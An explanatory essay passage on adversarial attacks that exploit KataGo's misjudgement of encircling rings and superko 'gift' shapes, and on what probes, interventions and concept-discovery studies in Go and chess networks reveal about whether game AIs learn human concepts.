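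Wu describes the problem differently in the Go Magic interview. In a race to capture, the groups can have different numbers of liberties and may share some of them, and a player may need a preparatory move before filling others. Large eyes are worth more liberties than small ones, kos add further possibilities, and three or four groups can be involved at once. A ring can occur with any combination of these. Normal play explores the combinations well for ordinary groups but hardly at all for rings, and KataGo extrapolates badly from ordinary groups to rings. Training on hand-made examples fixes most of the errors, but Wu thinks the network will always fail on some configuration with a large enough ring and the right mix of other factors.

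According to Wu, KataGo has many separate flaws, and an adversary that is already winning by exploiting one has no incentive to find others. This would explain why the adversaries' rings and inner groups look so different. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raised this concern in 2023, before most of the retraining. It said KataGo might have a few problems that its developers could fix, or "a huge field of miscalibrations" in which someone can always train a new adversary. Every published attempt against a retrained KataGo has since produced a new adversary, though some of the attacks fail when KataGo searches more.

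Wu agrees with the other account about people, saying that they can often grasp the key idea from a few examples, whereas networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation. He points out that the two-headed dragon, a living ring whose eyes look false, confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

KataGo's training can't cover every combination of ring and inner group because there are too many, but that doesn't explain why KataGo fails when the right move is easy. A player who knows how to count liberties doesn't need to have seen a particular combination before. In the attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, the defender only has to capture a weak group in time. If KataGo failed only in complicated races, we could infer little about its concepts from its errors, but it also fails in simple ones.

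On the other hand, KataGo improved more than a network with no usable notion of a ring should have. At 4,096 visits, the final network from the nine rounds won about 95 percent of its games against two adversaries it had not faced in training. Pelrine's failed attempts also suggest that the December 2023 network often detected the danger. KataGo has learned more from retraining than memorised positions, but what it has learned generalises far less than a human's understanding does.

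A famous Go problem supports Wu's point that rare positions cause trouble even without a ring. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, contains a chain of more than a dozen stones with one liberty left, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses the opponent a larger race. Wu says that a program trained only on normal games is "basically hopeless" here, since this situation almost never occurs in them. He trained a version of KataGo on this one position for a week, and about halfway through, it began to find promising new moves. The problem has also occupied strong human players for centuries, so while it shows that rarity can cause large errors, it doesn't explain errors that an amateur would avoid.

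A better comparison would use fights without rings that are as rare in self-play as rings are and as easy for people to judge. If KataGo misjudged these fights equally often, rarity would be enough to explain its errors. If it judged most of them correctly, that would favour the view of Tseng and colleagues that it lacks something specific to rings.

Researchers could also generate many positions that vary in ring length, liberties, eyes and the shape of the inner group, train KataGo on some combinations and test it on the others. If KataGo has many separate flaws, its errors should be scattered. It might misjudge a ring of 24 stones around one inner shape but judge the same ring correctly around another, and its errors on new combinations should decline gradually as the training covers more of them. If KataGo instead lacks a single distinction, it should make a consistent kind of error,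 such as overrating doomed rings of every kind. More examples would then help mainly with positions similar to those it trained on, unless KataGo learned the distinction and improved on all ring positions at once.

The nine rounds can't distinguish between the two accounts, because under either account fixing one variant would leave others open. Intervening on the channels that respond to closed rings might be more informative. If the same adjustment corrected KataGo's judgement in every variant, the errors would have a common cause, whereas Wu's description would fit better if each variant needed a different adjustment.

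The accounts also imply different remedies, although neither side commits to just one. If the flaws are separate, a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them. Tseng and colleagues think this may be possible if researchers develop much more efficient ways of finding attacks. They also suggest training against a population of different players, or letting the program keep learning while an adversary searches for weaknesses. Wu says nobody really knows how to make a network reliable in these positions.

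### KataGo in late 2026

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and the program has changed a great deal since. KataGo's training website lists a series of larger convolutional networks that began that month. In March and April 2026, the site added two strong networks from outside contributors, one of which also began generating self-play games.

The bigger change is the move to transformers. KataGo version 1.16.5, from May 2026, added experimental support for training them, but the program couldn't run them until version 1.17.0, released on 29 July. The developers called the new networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August they uploaded the first transformers to the public training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. By 15 September they reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the transformers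 were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems they were trying to fix. A transformer now has the highest reliable rating on the training run's site.

No one appears to have published tests on ring positions for these networks or for the convolutional networks from 2025 and early 2026. KataGo's announcements don't mention rings. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no figures and doesn't say whether any of the fights involved rings.

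The official ratings can't fill this gap because they come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, and none of those networks has been trained to trap the others in a ring. Shin Jin-seo's match in July doesn't fill it either, since he won by playing ordinary Go.

Switching to transformers is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable. However, their transformer learned only from games between transformers, while KataGo's first transformers must have learned largely from games by earlier networks, because they appeared before self-play switched to transformers. If the developers have kept the ring positions in the training run, those games include many examples of rings. The run was producing about 408,000 games a week in the latest figures on the site, so if 0.3 percent of them started with a ring on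 the board, that would be about 1,200 games a week.

*ResTNet* (2024), an earlier version of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reports that the network mixing the two architectures cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44 percent to 23.91 percent on 24 games with circular patterns. However, the adversary in these tests had not adapted to the new network, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well until someone adapted the adversary to them.

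Anyone can download KataGo's networks and many of the adversaries' games, so it would be easy to run the new networks on the deciding positions from those games and see whether they still make the known mistakes. But to find out whether they have learned the concept, someone would have to train a new adversary against them.

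## Missing concepts, near-copies and alien concepts

To test whether a network has learned the concept of a ring, researchers need some idea of what would count as having it. KataGo can't describe the board in words, so they can only compare what its judgements depend on with what a person's depend on.

A program is missing a human concept if the distinction doesn't affect its judgement, even in positions where that distinction decides the game. A near-copy is a learned concept that agrees with a human one in almost all positions. If KataGo does count liberties as a running sum, that count is its most important near-copy. An alien concept is a distinction the program uses well but humans have no name for.

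"Almost all" depends on where the positions come from. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the human concept applies to a position $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $g(x)$ be the program's version of the concept, and let $D$ be the positions that arise in the program's own games. For a near-copy, the error rate

$$\varepsilon = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[g(x)\neq h(x)\big]$$

is small but not zero. An adversary doesn't draw its positions from $D$. It steers towards positions where $g$ and $h$ differ, so a small $\varepsilon$ gives little protection against it.

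Whether a concept is missing also depends on which positions are considered. Across all positions, KataGo's 2022 network distinguished living groups from dead ones very well. But when a group formed a large ring with few liberties, whether it was alive or dead hardly affected the network's predictions, so the concept of life was nearly missing in those positions.

### Testing for a concept

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts a human concept from the numbers inside the network, called activations. Researchers fit it on some positions and check it on others. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use it.

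Editing a position tests more directly whether the program uses a concept. The researcher changes whether the concept applies, while changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the program's forecast changes. Wu did this when he cut the rings. Changing only the concept is hard because a single stone affects many features of a Go position.

An intervention changes the network's activations while keeping the board position the same, for example by copying in activations from another position. If the network then plays as though the concept applied, those activations influence its choice of move.

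None of these methods can distinguish a concept from a good near-copy using only ordinary positions. Distinguishing them requires new positions where the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer. Training an adapted adversary can find such positions automatically, but only those that let the adversary win games.

An alien concept has no name, so nobody can label or edit positions for it. Researchers instead have to start from the activations and then check whether the pattern they find helps anyone play better.

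### Concepts in the rules and concepts that players invented

The rules define a liberty, so a program that miscounts liberties is wrong. They also determine whether a group is alive, because that depends only on what happens under correct play, even if nobody can work it out. When KataGo treats a doomed ring of stones as safe, the capture shows that it was wrong.

Players invented other concepts to help them judge positions that they can't read to the end. Influence is the effect of stones on nearby areas that nobody owns yet. Thickness describes a strong formation that has few weaknesses and will help in later fights. The rules don't define either concept, and strong players can disagree about how thick a position is. If a program's judgements don't follow these concepts, it may be dividing up the board in another way that works as well or better, so only its results can show whether the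 difference is a mistake.

Some concepts fall in between. Wu points out that experts care about a group's "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture it, and seldom about its literal number of liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move, the capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. A group's number of fighting liberties can also depend on a ko, or on which enemy group it is racing against.

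KataGo's input already includes information about literal liberties, and Wu expects Go networks to learn something closer to the fighting count, so an internal value that differs from the literal count may not be an error. He recommends studying eyes instead, because players only need to count them up to two and a miscount would be a definite and visible mistake.

### The gift attack

In the clearest example of a missing concept, which doesn't involve a ring, an adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Tseng and colleagues also found this adversary when they attacked KataGo's December 2023 network. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

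The attack uses a shape that players call "sending two, returning one". In this invented example from the lower left corner of a larger board, KataGo plays Black (X). Black's stones on the right are safe. White's two stones belong to a group that has one eye elsewhere and needs another to live.

```
    A B C D
2   O O X X
1   . X . X
```

Black can leave this corner alone. If White plays A1, Black connects at C1, and White has no eye here. But if Black plays A1, the two black stones have a single liberty at C1, and White captures both by playing there. White's new stone has one liberty, at B1, but Black can't recapture it because that would repeat the position in the diagram, which positional superko forbids. Black has to play elsewhere, White plays B1, and A1 becomes the second eye that brings White's dead group back to life.

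Under situational superko, Black could recapture, because the repeated position would now have White to move instead of Black. The exchange would then amount to a pass by Black. Both versions of the rule would allow the recapture if Black had played A1 before B1, because it would produce a new position.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs in positions from the attack and found that its forecasts didn't vary when he changed the superko rule, even though that change can decide whether a large group lives. Changing the rule isolates its effect unusually well, because the stones stay the same and the rule is one of the network's inputs. Another input marks forbidden moves, but it comes too late to help, because Black's recapture becomes illegal only after White has taken the two stones.

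Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule matters in fewer than 0.1 percent of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in real games with a harmless order of moves, so KataGo may have learned that the gift is safe.

In one published game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. At move 206 it first offered the adversary two stones to capture, which was harmless then, and it repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost the game.

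Search corrects this mistake more easily than the one about rings, and the attack doesn't work at high visit counts. Wu describes the mistake as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, in both the policy head and the value head. Kellin Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo had one visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could still set up the shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The researchers suspect that the adversary has to balance the values of moves across the board so that KataGo finds no much better move elsewhere but doesn't search the area closely either. This balancing would be hard for a person to learn.

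A human defender wouldn't need to understand superko to avoid this loss, because the gift gains nothing under any version of the rule. KataGo therefore fails in two ways, by ignoring a rule that decides the game and by making a pointless move that most people would never consider.

### Nim, where an approximation is useless

In Nim, a simpler game than Go, self-play programs have trouble with a rule that people can state exactly. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule for who is winning uses the number of ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even.

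Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Each column contains two ones, so the player to move is losing. Adding one counter to the last heap makes the sizes 011, 101 and 111, and the last column then contains three ones. The player to move now wins by removing the extra counter.

Zhou and Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that adjusting its training settings did little to remove its difficulties. Neural networks are known to have trouble with parity (whether a number is odd or even). Zhou and Riis argue that the problem in these games is more serious than parity alone because the difficulties compound. The problem probably extends beyond Nim, since a theorem relates every impartial game (one in which both players always have the same moves available) to Nim heaps.

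Parity is hard to learn gradually because a partial count doesn't help. In Nim, if every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd, so someone who overlooks one heap gets the wrong answer. In Go, by contrast, a rough count of liberties is good enough in most positions, so a program can become superhuman with near-copies of such concepts.

The comparison has limits. KataGo's mistakes are usually explained by a lack of relevant examples, but that can't explain the Nim program's failure, because parity matters on every move in Nim. Also, most people learn the Nim rule from an explanation, which self-play doesn't provide.

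### Ladders, a weakness that programs mostly overcame

In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends it, and the same exchange repeats in a staircase across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain. If it runs into a suitable defending stone, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes. The outcome can depend on one stone on the far side of the board. Beginners learn this quickly, but programs had trouble with it for years.

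Leela Zero received no information about ladders except the stones themselves, so its successive networks show how its ladder reading developed. In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested seven of them as both attacker and defender on one ladder that works and one that doesn't. A network with 5 blocks of layers had trained on about 1.5 million games and could challenge strong amateurs, but it failed on the working ladder even with 2,000 playouts (roughly the same as visits).

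Performance did not improve steadily with network size. All seven networks were tested on the broken ladder. The small ones evaluated it correctly, but those with 10, 15 and 20 blocks read a few steps, wrongly evaluated the ladder as working and stopped. A 40-block network evaluated both ladders correctly without reading them out.

Another participant suggested moving the ladder breaker one point at a time to see whether the 40-block network would detect when it stopped working. This would have shown whether the network was judging the ladder itself or treating any stone in the opposite corner as a breaker. A third participant found that a later 40-block network could still misjudge a ladder. After Black had placed a distant ladder breaker, the network considered a reply for White that didn't repair the ladder. In 1.3 million playouts, it tried Black's escape, which now worked, only three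 times. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position with 252 playouts.

KataGo's advantage there may come from its hand-made ladder input. An ordinary program works out the ladders and gives the network the result. This repaired the weakness in play, but it makes KataGo's skill with ladders weak evidence of what a network would learn by itself.

Haoxing Du and her collaborators identified which parts of a 40-block Leela Zero network handle ladders. They made 50 pairs of boards with a ladder, identical except that one board in each pair had a breaker. The policy head typically gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7 percent when the ladder worked and 3.4 percent when there was a breaker.

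The researchers then ran the network on the board without the breaker and replaced some of its activations with those from the board with the breaker. Copying one of the 256 channels in the first five layers produced 79.9 percent of the full change, measured on a logarithmic scale. This replaced 1,805 numbers, or one in 2,048 of those that the network passes between its layers. The next most important channel produced 15.7 percent. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer, so the network's assessment of the ladder appears almost as early as it could.

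This is much stronger evidence than a probe would be, because changing the channel changed the move. But the experiment covered only ladders running in a single diagonal direction, out of four, with the simplest kind of breaker. Leela Zero uses a separate mechanism for each direction, whereas a person applies one idea of a ladder to all four. The researchers also couldn't fully explain how the network computes the channel. The 154 components they identified as important accounted for less than half of the channel's effect.

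Distant stones decide the result in ladders as well as rings, so distance alone can't make a concept unlearnable for a convolutional network. The important difference is probably that ladders matter more often. They are a constant possibility in ordinary games, and a program that misjudges them loses to one that doesn't, so self-play steadily rewards judging them correctly.

Tseng and colleagues' transformer showed a different kind of weakness when it lost in the Flying Dagger opening. That opening is hard for people too, and a player can know every relevant concept and still lose track of the play. The loss shows a gap in the transformer's experience, but it doesn't reveal any distinction that people draw and the transformer lacks.

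### What probes have found

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked for human Go terms inside two networks. One had learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned through self-play. The researchers collected about 10,000 games that human reviewers had commented on and trained probes to predict from the networks' activations which terms a comment would contain.

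The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91 and "ko" scored 0.86, but "eye" scored only 0.73 and "cut" 0.65. The last two scores are low partly because reviewers don't mention every eye on the board. When they used simple rules to label eyes, cuts, ladders and walls, the researchers found that the average score rose to 0.98.

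ELF OpenGo still misjudges rings about as badly as KataGo, according to Wu's tests. A probe can recognise eyes almost perfectly in ordinary games while the program fails in the rare positions where knowing about eyes and liberties matters most. Even a perfect score on a normal test set would prove little about those positions. If 30 positions in a test set of 30,000 contained weak rings, a probe for living groups could be wrong about all 30 and still be 99.9 percent accurate.

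Tomlin and colleagues also tested 60 ordinary words as controls. Go terms were clearly easier to predict overall, but "opponents" scored 0.89 for ELF OpenGo, higher than "ko". The word probably appears in comments on particular kinds of position, and the probe detects those positions, so the high score doesn't show that the network has a special concept behind the word.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did a larger study of the chess version of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written functions for features such as king safety and threats, and wrote another 116 themselves. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

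Many concepts were hard to predict at first and became much easier after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The same probes did worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero's training must have made information that was already in the input more accessible. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), illustrates this with an encrypted picture, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to use.

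McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts help predict the output of AlphaZero's value head. Their model based only on the numbers of pieces gave piece values close to the ones beginners learn. Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns combinations of pieces, had almost no weight in a similar model. A probe could find it in the early layers but not in the last layer before the value head. The network therefore contains this information but seems not to use it directly in its evaluation.

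A network that disagrees with a human measure isn't always wrong either. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely. Some of the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score came from positions where White could take Black's queen during an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures, whereas Stockfish leaves them to its search. The probe's errors in these positions may therefore reflect a better evaluation than Stockfish's score.

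The probes stopped improving around the middle of AlphaZero's 20 layers. The later layers may compute which move to play, or they may compute something that the human concepts don't cover. McGrath and colleagues also searched for patterns without using labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

### Unnamed concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of these unexplained concepts and teach them to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it rejected. If $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the two lines, they looked for a vector $v$ with few nonzero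 entries such that

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The vector then stands for something that the chosen plan has more of throughout. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each candidate, they collected positions where its vector separated good plans from bad ones. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in these positions and trained it on some of them. The candidate counted as teachable if this version then did better on the rest. The requirement that the earlier version not already know the concept removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

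To test for novelty, the second filter, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

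| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because a simple calculation from the gains and losses gives at least 0.3. With the larger error, the improvement would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but it is less certain than reported.

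In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later, which would otherwise have lost. The grandmasters described ideas like these as new, clever or "not natural".

The study has no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may simply have learned to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. The study counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores partly measure how well the grandmasters learned to imitate it.

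It is also unclear whether each vector represents a single concept. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what unites the puzzles for one concept. They also count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. The results are good evidence that AlphaZero had useful chess knowledge that the best players lacked, but weaker evidence that it divides up chess positions in ways people have no words for. The method also favours concepts that people can learn from a few examples, so the most alien ones might never pass the human test.

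### What Go players have learned from programs

Go players have had ten years to learn from superhuman programs. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, a former member of the AlphaGo team, points to a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human play improved after AlphaGo. But players could have made better moves by memorising openings, without learning new concepts.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", the extent to which chains and contested areas depend on each other. To calculate it, they repeatedly added a random stone to a position and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. If one stone affects many areas together, tension is high, and players can't settle one part of the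 board without considering the rest.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. Since 2016, professional games have come close to Leela Zero's level of tension. General improvement doesn't explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners' games have even more tension, but it comes from crowded local fights with many captures.

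The link with AI is plausible but not firmly established. The increase began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, at a time when programs were still far weaker than professionals. The measure also relies on KataGo's evaluation of the board. Cerioli and colleagues checked it against Leela Zero, but the two programs share at least one serious evaluation error.

Tension is also the researchers' own summary of a position, and they didn't find it inside a program. Go players already have a word, *aji*, for possibilities that remain in an unsettled area. Professionals may have learned from programs to leave more such areas open without acquiring a new concept. They find the resulting positions hard to handle. In games that are still close, their error rate rises steadily through the late middle game, while that of the compared programs stays low.

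## Does the value function divide up the board as humans do?

Go players describe KataGo's evaluations in the words they use for their own. They say that it considers a group alive or expects to win a race to capture. The attack with rings suggests that such descriptions are sometimes wrong, by the following argument:

1. A player who has the human concept of a living group judges simple instances correctly.
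2. KataGo's value function rates some doomed rings as safe with near certainty, although people find the positions simple. The error goes away when someone cuts the ring.
3. More search does not remove the error.
4. KataGo's concept of a living group is therefore not the human one, and describing its judgements in human terms is wrong in some positions.

The argument doesn't assume that KataGo thinks as people do, only that some distinctions affect its judgements.

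KataGo eventually found the right move in most of the test positions, so the statement about search is too strong. But search doesn't correct the value function, and the slow improvement means that the value function also misjudges many of the positions that follow, so the error isn't limited to one arrangement of stones.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's forecasts throughout each game with the final result. In games that the adversary won, the forecasts were less accurate than in self-play for most of the game and approached self-play accuracy only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Misjudgement does not explain all of this gap, because KataGo really was winning until it missed its last chance to save the ring. Its early forecasts of a win were therefore right about the position, even though it lost the game.

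### Slips of performance

KataGo might have the human concept of life and occasionally fail to apply it, just as people who understand addition sometimes get a sum wrong.

Slips usually vary from one attempt to the next, and a second look corrects them. KataGo's network doesn't get tired or distracted, and it gives the same evaluation whenever it receives the same input. Its error also depends on a particular feature of the board, which suggests a faulty concept, just as getting sums wrong only when they contain a 7 would suggest a faulty rule about 7s.

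KataGo could also have the concept but be unable to apply it in a single evaluation. People know what a number is and still can't count 40 dots at a glance, and the network has to evaluate every position in a fixed number of layers. The cut rings are almost as long as the closed ones, so group size can't be the main difficulty, though a closed loop may still need more computation than an open one. But a person who has no time to count the dots knows that their answer is a guess. KataGo's value function could reflect similar uncertainty with an estimate near 50 percent, but for the closed rings it gives 99 percent.

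Testing a model on pairs of similar positions can help distinguish random errors from a faulty rule. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) used 1,000 pairs to test a language-based Go model. In each pair, a local change decided whether the same move was atari, meaning that it left an enemy group with exactly one liberty. The model called the move atari in 72.7 percent of the positions where it was, but it gave the same answer to both positions in 83.9 percent of pairs and got both right in only 14.6 percent. If its errors in the two positions had been independent, it would have got both right in about 29 percent of pairs. The model may be responding to local features that usually go with few liberties, without working out whether exactly one is left.

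KataGo does far better than this in ordinary positions, but its errors on closed rings are also systematic, which suggests a faulty rule rather than isolated mistakes.

### Rare positions and opponents who never change

People also misjudge unusual groups, such as the two-headed dragon. Perhaps no concept works in every rare position, and it is unfair to hold only KataGo to that standard.

The comparison is also uneven because nobody has trained an adversary against a human whose play stays fixed. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against fixed versions of KataGo. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need more than 340 years to play that many, and would learn from the losses.

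In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, readers discussed attacks on a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. One doubted that a person who trained an attack by querying the simulation millions of times would really be the one beating Carlsen. The explainer's author expected the training to find flaws and win consistently, but thought that only a top grandmaster could exploit any pattern that people could understand. By contrast, a novice-level program can exploit KataGo's flaw.

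No experiment has tested either prediction. Researchers could train an adversary against a network that imitates human moves, but the adversary might find flaws in the imitation that human players don't have.

A person who never changed would probably have some simple blind spots. Optical illusions fool people the same way every time, even people who know about them. But someone who knows that two equal lines look unequal can measure them. Similarly, a Go player who doubts a first impression can count liberties. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo, however, can check an evaluation only by searching further with the same value function.

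The first step of the argument therefore needs correcting. KataGo's value function is more like a player's first impression than a considered judgement, and people might also misjudge rings if they had only a second to look. We can fairly expect a player with the human concept to judge them correctly after a little time to count. KataGo doesn't meet this standard either, since it failed to prevent captures three moves away when searching with 5,000 visits.

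### Wrong about life or right about something else

KataGo seems to divide up the board as people do but to be mistaken about some groups. The rules determine whether the opponent can capture the ring, so KataGo's error looks like a mistake about whether a particular oak is dead. People who disagree about the oak share the concept and one of them is wrong, whereas people who disagree about whether a tall shrub is a tree may be dividing up plants differently.

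But a mistake about life can result from dividing up the board differently. Suppose KataGo does count liberties as a running sum and gets 16 for a ring that has four. It has miscounted the liberties but calculated the running sum correctly, so both descriptions fit this ring. However, only the running sum predicts which other rings KataGo will overrate and by how much, so it would be the more useful description if further tests confirmed it.

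The value function's forecast might even be accurate when KataGo plays itself, because neither side would try to capture the ring. The best translation of KataGo's judgement would then be "this group will survive when KataGo plays itself", which agrees with "this group is alive" in nearly every position.

Researchers could test this by having KataGo play both sides from positions with doomed rings. If the ring's owner won about 99 percent of the games, the value function's forecast would be accurate, and it would be a mistake to interpret it as meaning that the ring is "alive." If the owner often lost, the forecast would be wrong even as a prediction of KataGo's games against itself.

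The evidence so far suggests that KataGo's value function separates living groups from dead ones almost exactly as people do, but judges closed rings differently. When someone cuts the ring, KataGo usually agrees with a person again, so these positions give no sign that it works with units completely unlike groups and liberties. The edits don't show whether KataGo misjudges liberties, eyes or the ring as a whole.

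### The dispute over natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different learners studying the same world end up with largely the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world are much more useful than others. If this is true, people should be able to find familiar concepts inside AI systems. *Natural Latents* (2025) argues that there is already ample evidence of this convergence, both between people and AI systems and among AI systems, but that the mathematics to guarantee it has been missing.

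*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been "utterly certain" that programs like AlphaGo would learn liberties and living groups robustly, because Go is simple and has few concepts. It therefore counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

One commenter explains that a near miss is a problem because natural concepts are supposed to attract any learner that comes close to them. A learner should therefore not settle on a concept that is almost identical to a natural one, but KataGo appears to have done so with liberties. Its version agrees with the real one so often that only an opponent looking for the difference would find it.

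Others in the same discussion draw different conclusions. One commenter says that KataGo almost learned the natural concept and that methods for making networks more robust would probably bring it closer, but later became less sure. Another sees the attack itself as a sign of natural abstractions, because people can describe what the adversary does in terms of living groups and races to capture, even though it could have won with moves that made no sense to anyone.

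Wu replied that KataGo could have learned either of two simple concepts, the correct count or the running sum, which is easier to compute. So few positions in its games distinguished the two that a small difference in how easily the network could learn them would determine which one it acquired.

This reply explains the failure by weakening the hypothesis. If a learner adopts the easier calculation whenever the data fit more than one, then what counts as natural depends on the learner and its experience as well as on the world. This fits the behaviour of other programs, several of which misjudge the same kind of position. One of the attack's researchers suggests in the comments that similar training methods lead to similar rules of thumb. These programs seem to have converged more with each other than with people. The transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues has the same weakness, although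 nobody has shown that it uses the same shortcut.

Retraining tests this further, because the new positions with rings do distinguish the two concepts. If learners had a strong tendency to find the correct count, KataGo should have learned it once the data favoured it. The networks improved but remained vulnerable to new variants, and Tseng and colleagues write that what the networks learned doesn't seem to "generalize smoothly between these variations". Wu can answer that the extra positions cover only some of the cases, but people can learn the concept without seeing every case.

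People are also a poor comparison for this hypothesis because they learn what a liberty is from the rules and practise counting liberties as beginners. KataGo receives some information about liberties as input, but no instructions for judging a whole group.

*Natural Latents* gives two conditions that guarantee that one agent can translate a concept into the concepts of another, provided both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. The parts of the observation must be independent of each other once the concept's value is known, and each part alone must be enough to work out that value. For example, a coin's bias roughly meets both conditions if the parts are two long series of tosses. The guarantee still holds approximately when a concept only roughly meets the conditions.

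A ring's liberty count doesn't meet these conditions if the parts are regions of the board, because one can't tell from half of the ring how many liberties the other half has. KataGo and a person also make different predictions about doomed rings. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence here, and KataGo's failure doesn't contradict it.

In another forum exchange, one commenter argued that Go should have been the easy case for a different reason, which is that the rules determine which groups live and KataGo's reward depends on it. The commenter's concern was that a learner that misses even this concept may be less likely to find one such as moral goodness, which nobody knows how to write into a reward. Someone replied that convolutional networks were probably to blame and that better methods would fix the problem. The transformer's failure has since weakened that reply.

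KataGo is good evidence against the hypothesis that all capable learners converge on exactly the same concepts, but it hardly counts against a looser version, in which their concepts agree in nearly all the situations they meet.

### A false forecast or a different aim

If KataGo's concepts differ from human ones, a description of its goal might also be wrong. This is easy to check in Go, because the rules fix the reward. KataGo's developers set it to maximise its chance of winning, with a small weight on the final score to discourage aimless moves when it is far ahead. When KataGo loses a large ring, it loses both the game and many points. The attack therefore shows that KataGo forecasts wrongly, and gives no evidence that it has a different goal.

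KataGo's search mostly looks for positions that the value function rates highly, and when a ring is doomed, these are not the winning positions. KataGo's aim is still to win, since the value function is only a substitute for the result of the game and stops mattering whenever the search reaches the actual result.

This would be harder to settle from KataGo's moves alone. In an invented example, two players can each save a ring or play elsewhere. Player A tries to win but forecasts incorrectly, while Player B forecasts correctly but tries to lose any game in which it has such a ring.

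| | Save the ring | Play elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of winning | 95% | 2% |
| A's forecast of its chance of winning | 97% | 99% |
| Value of the move to A, if a win is worth 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| B's forecast of its chance of winning | 95% | 2% |
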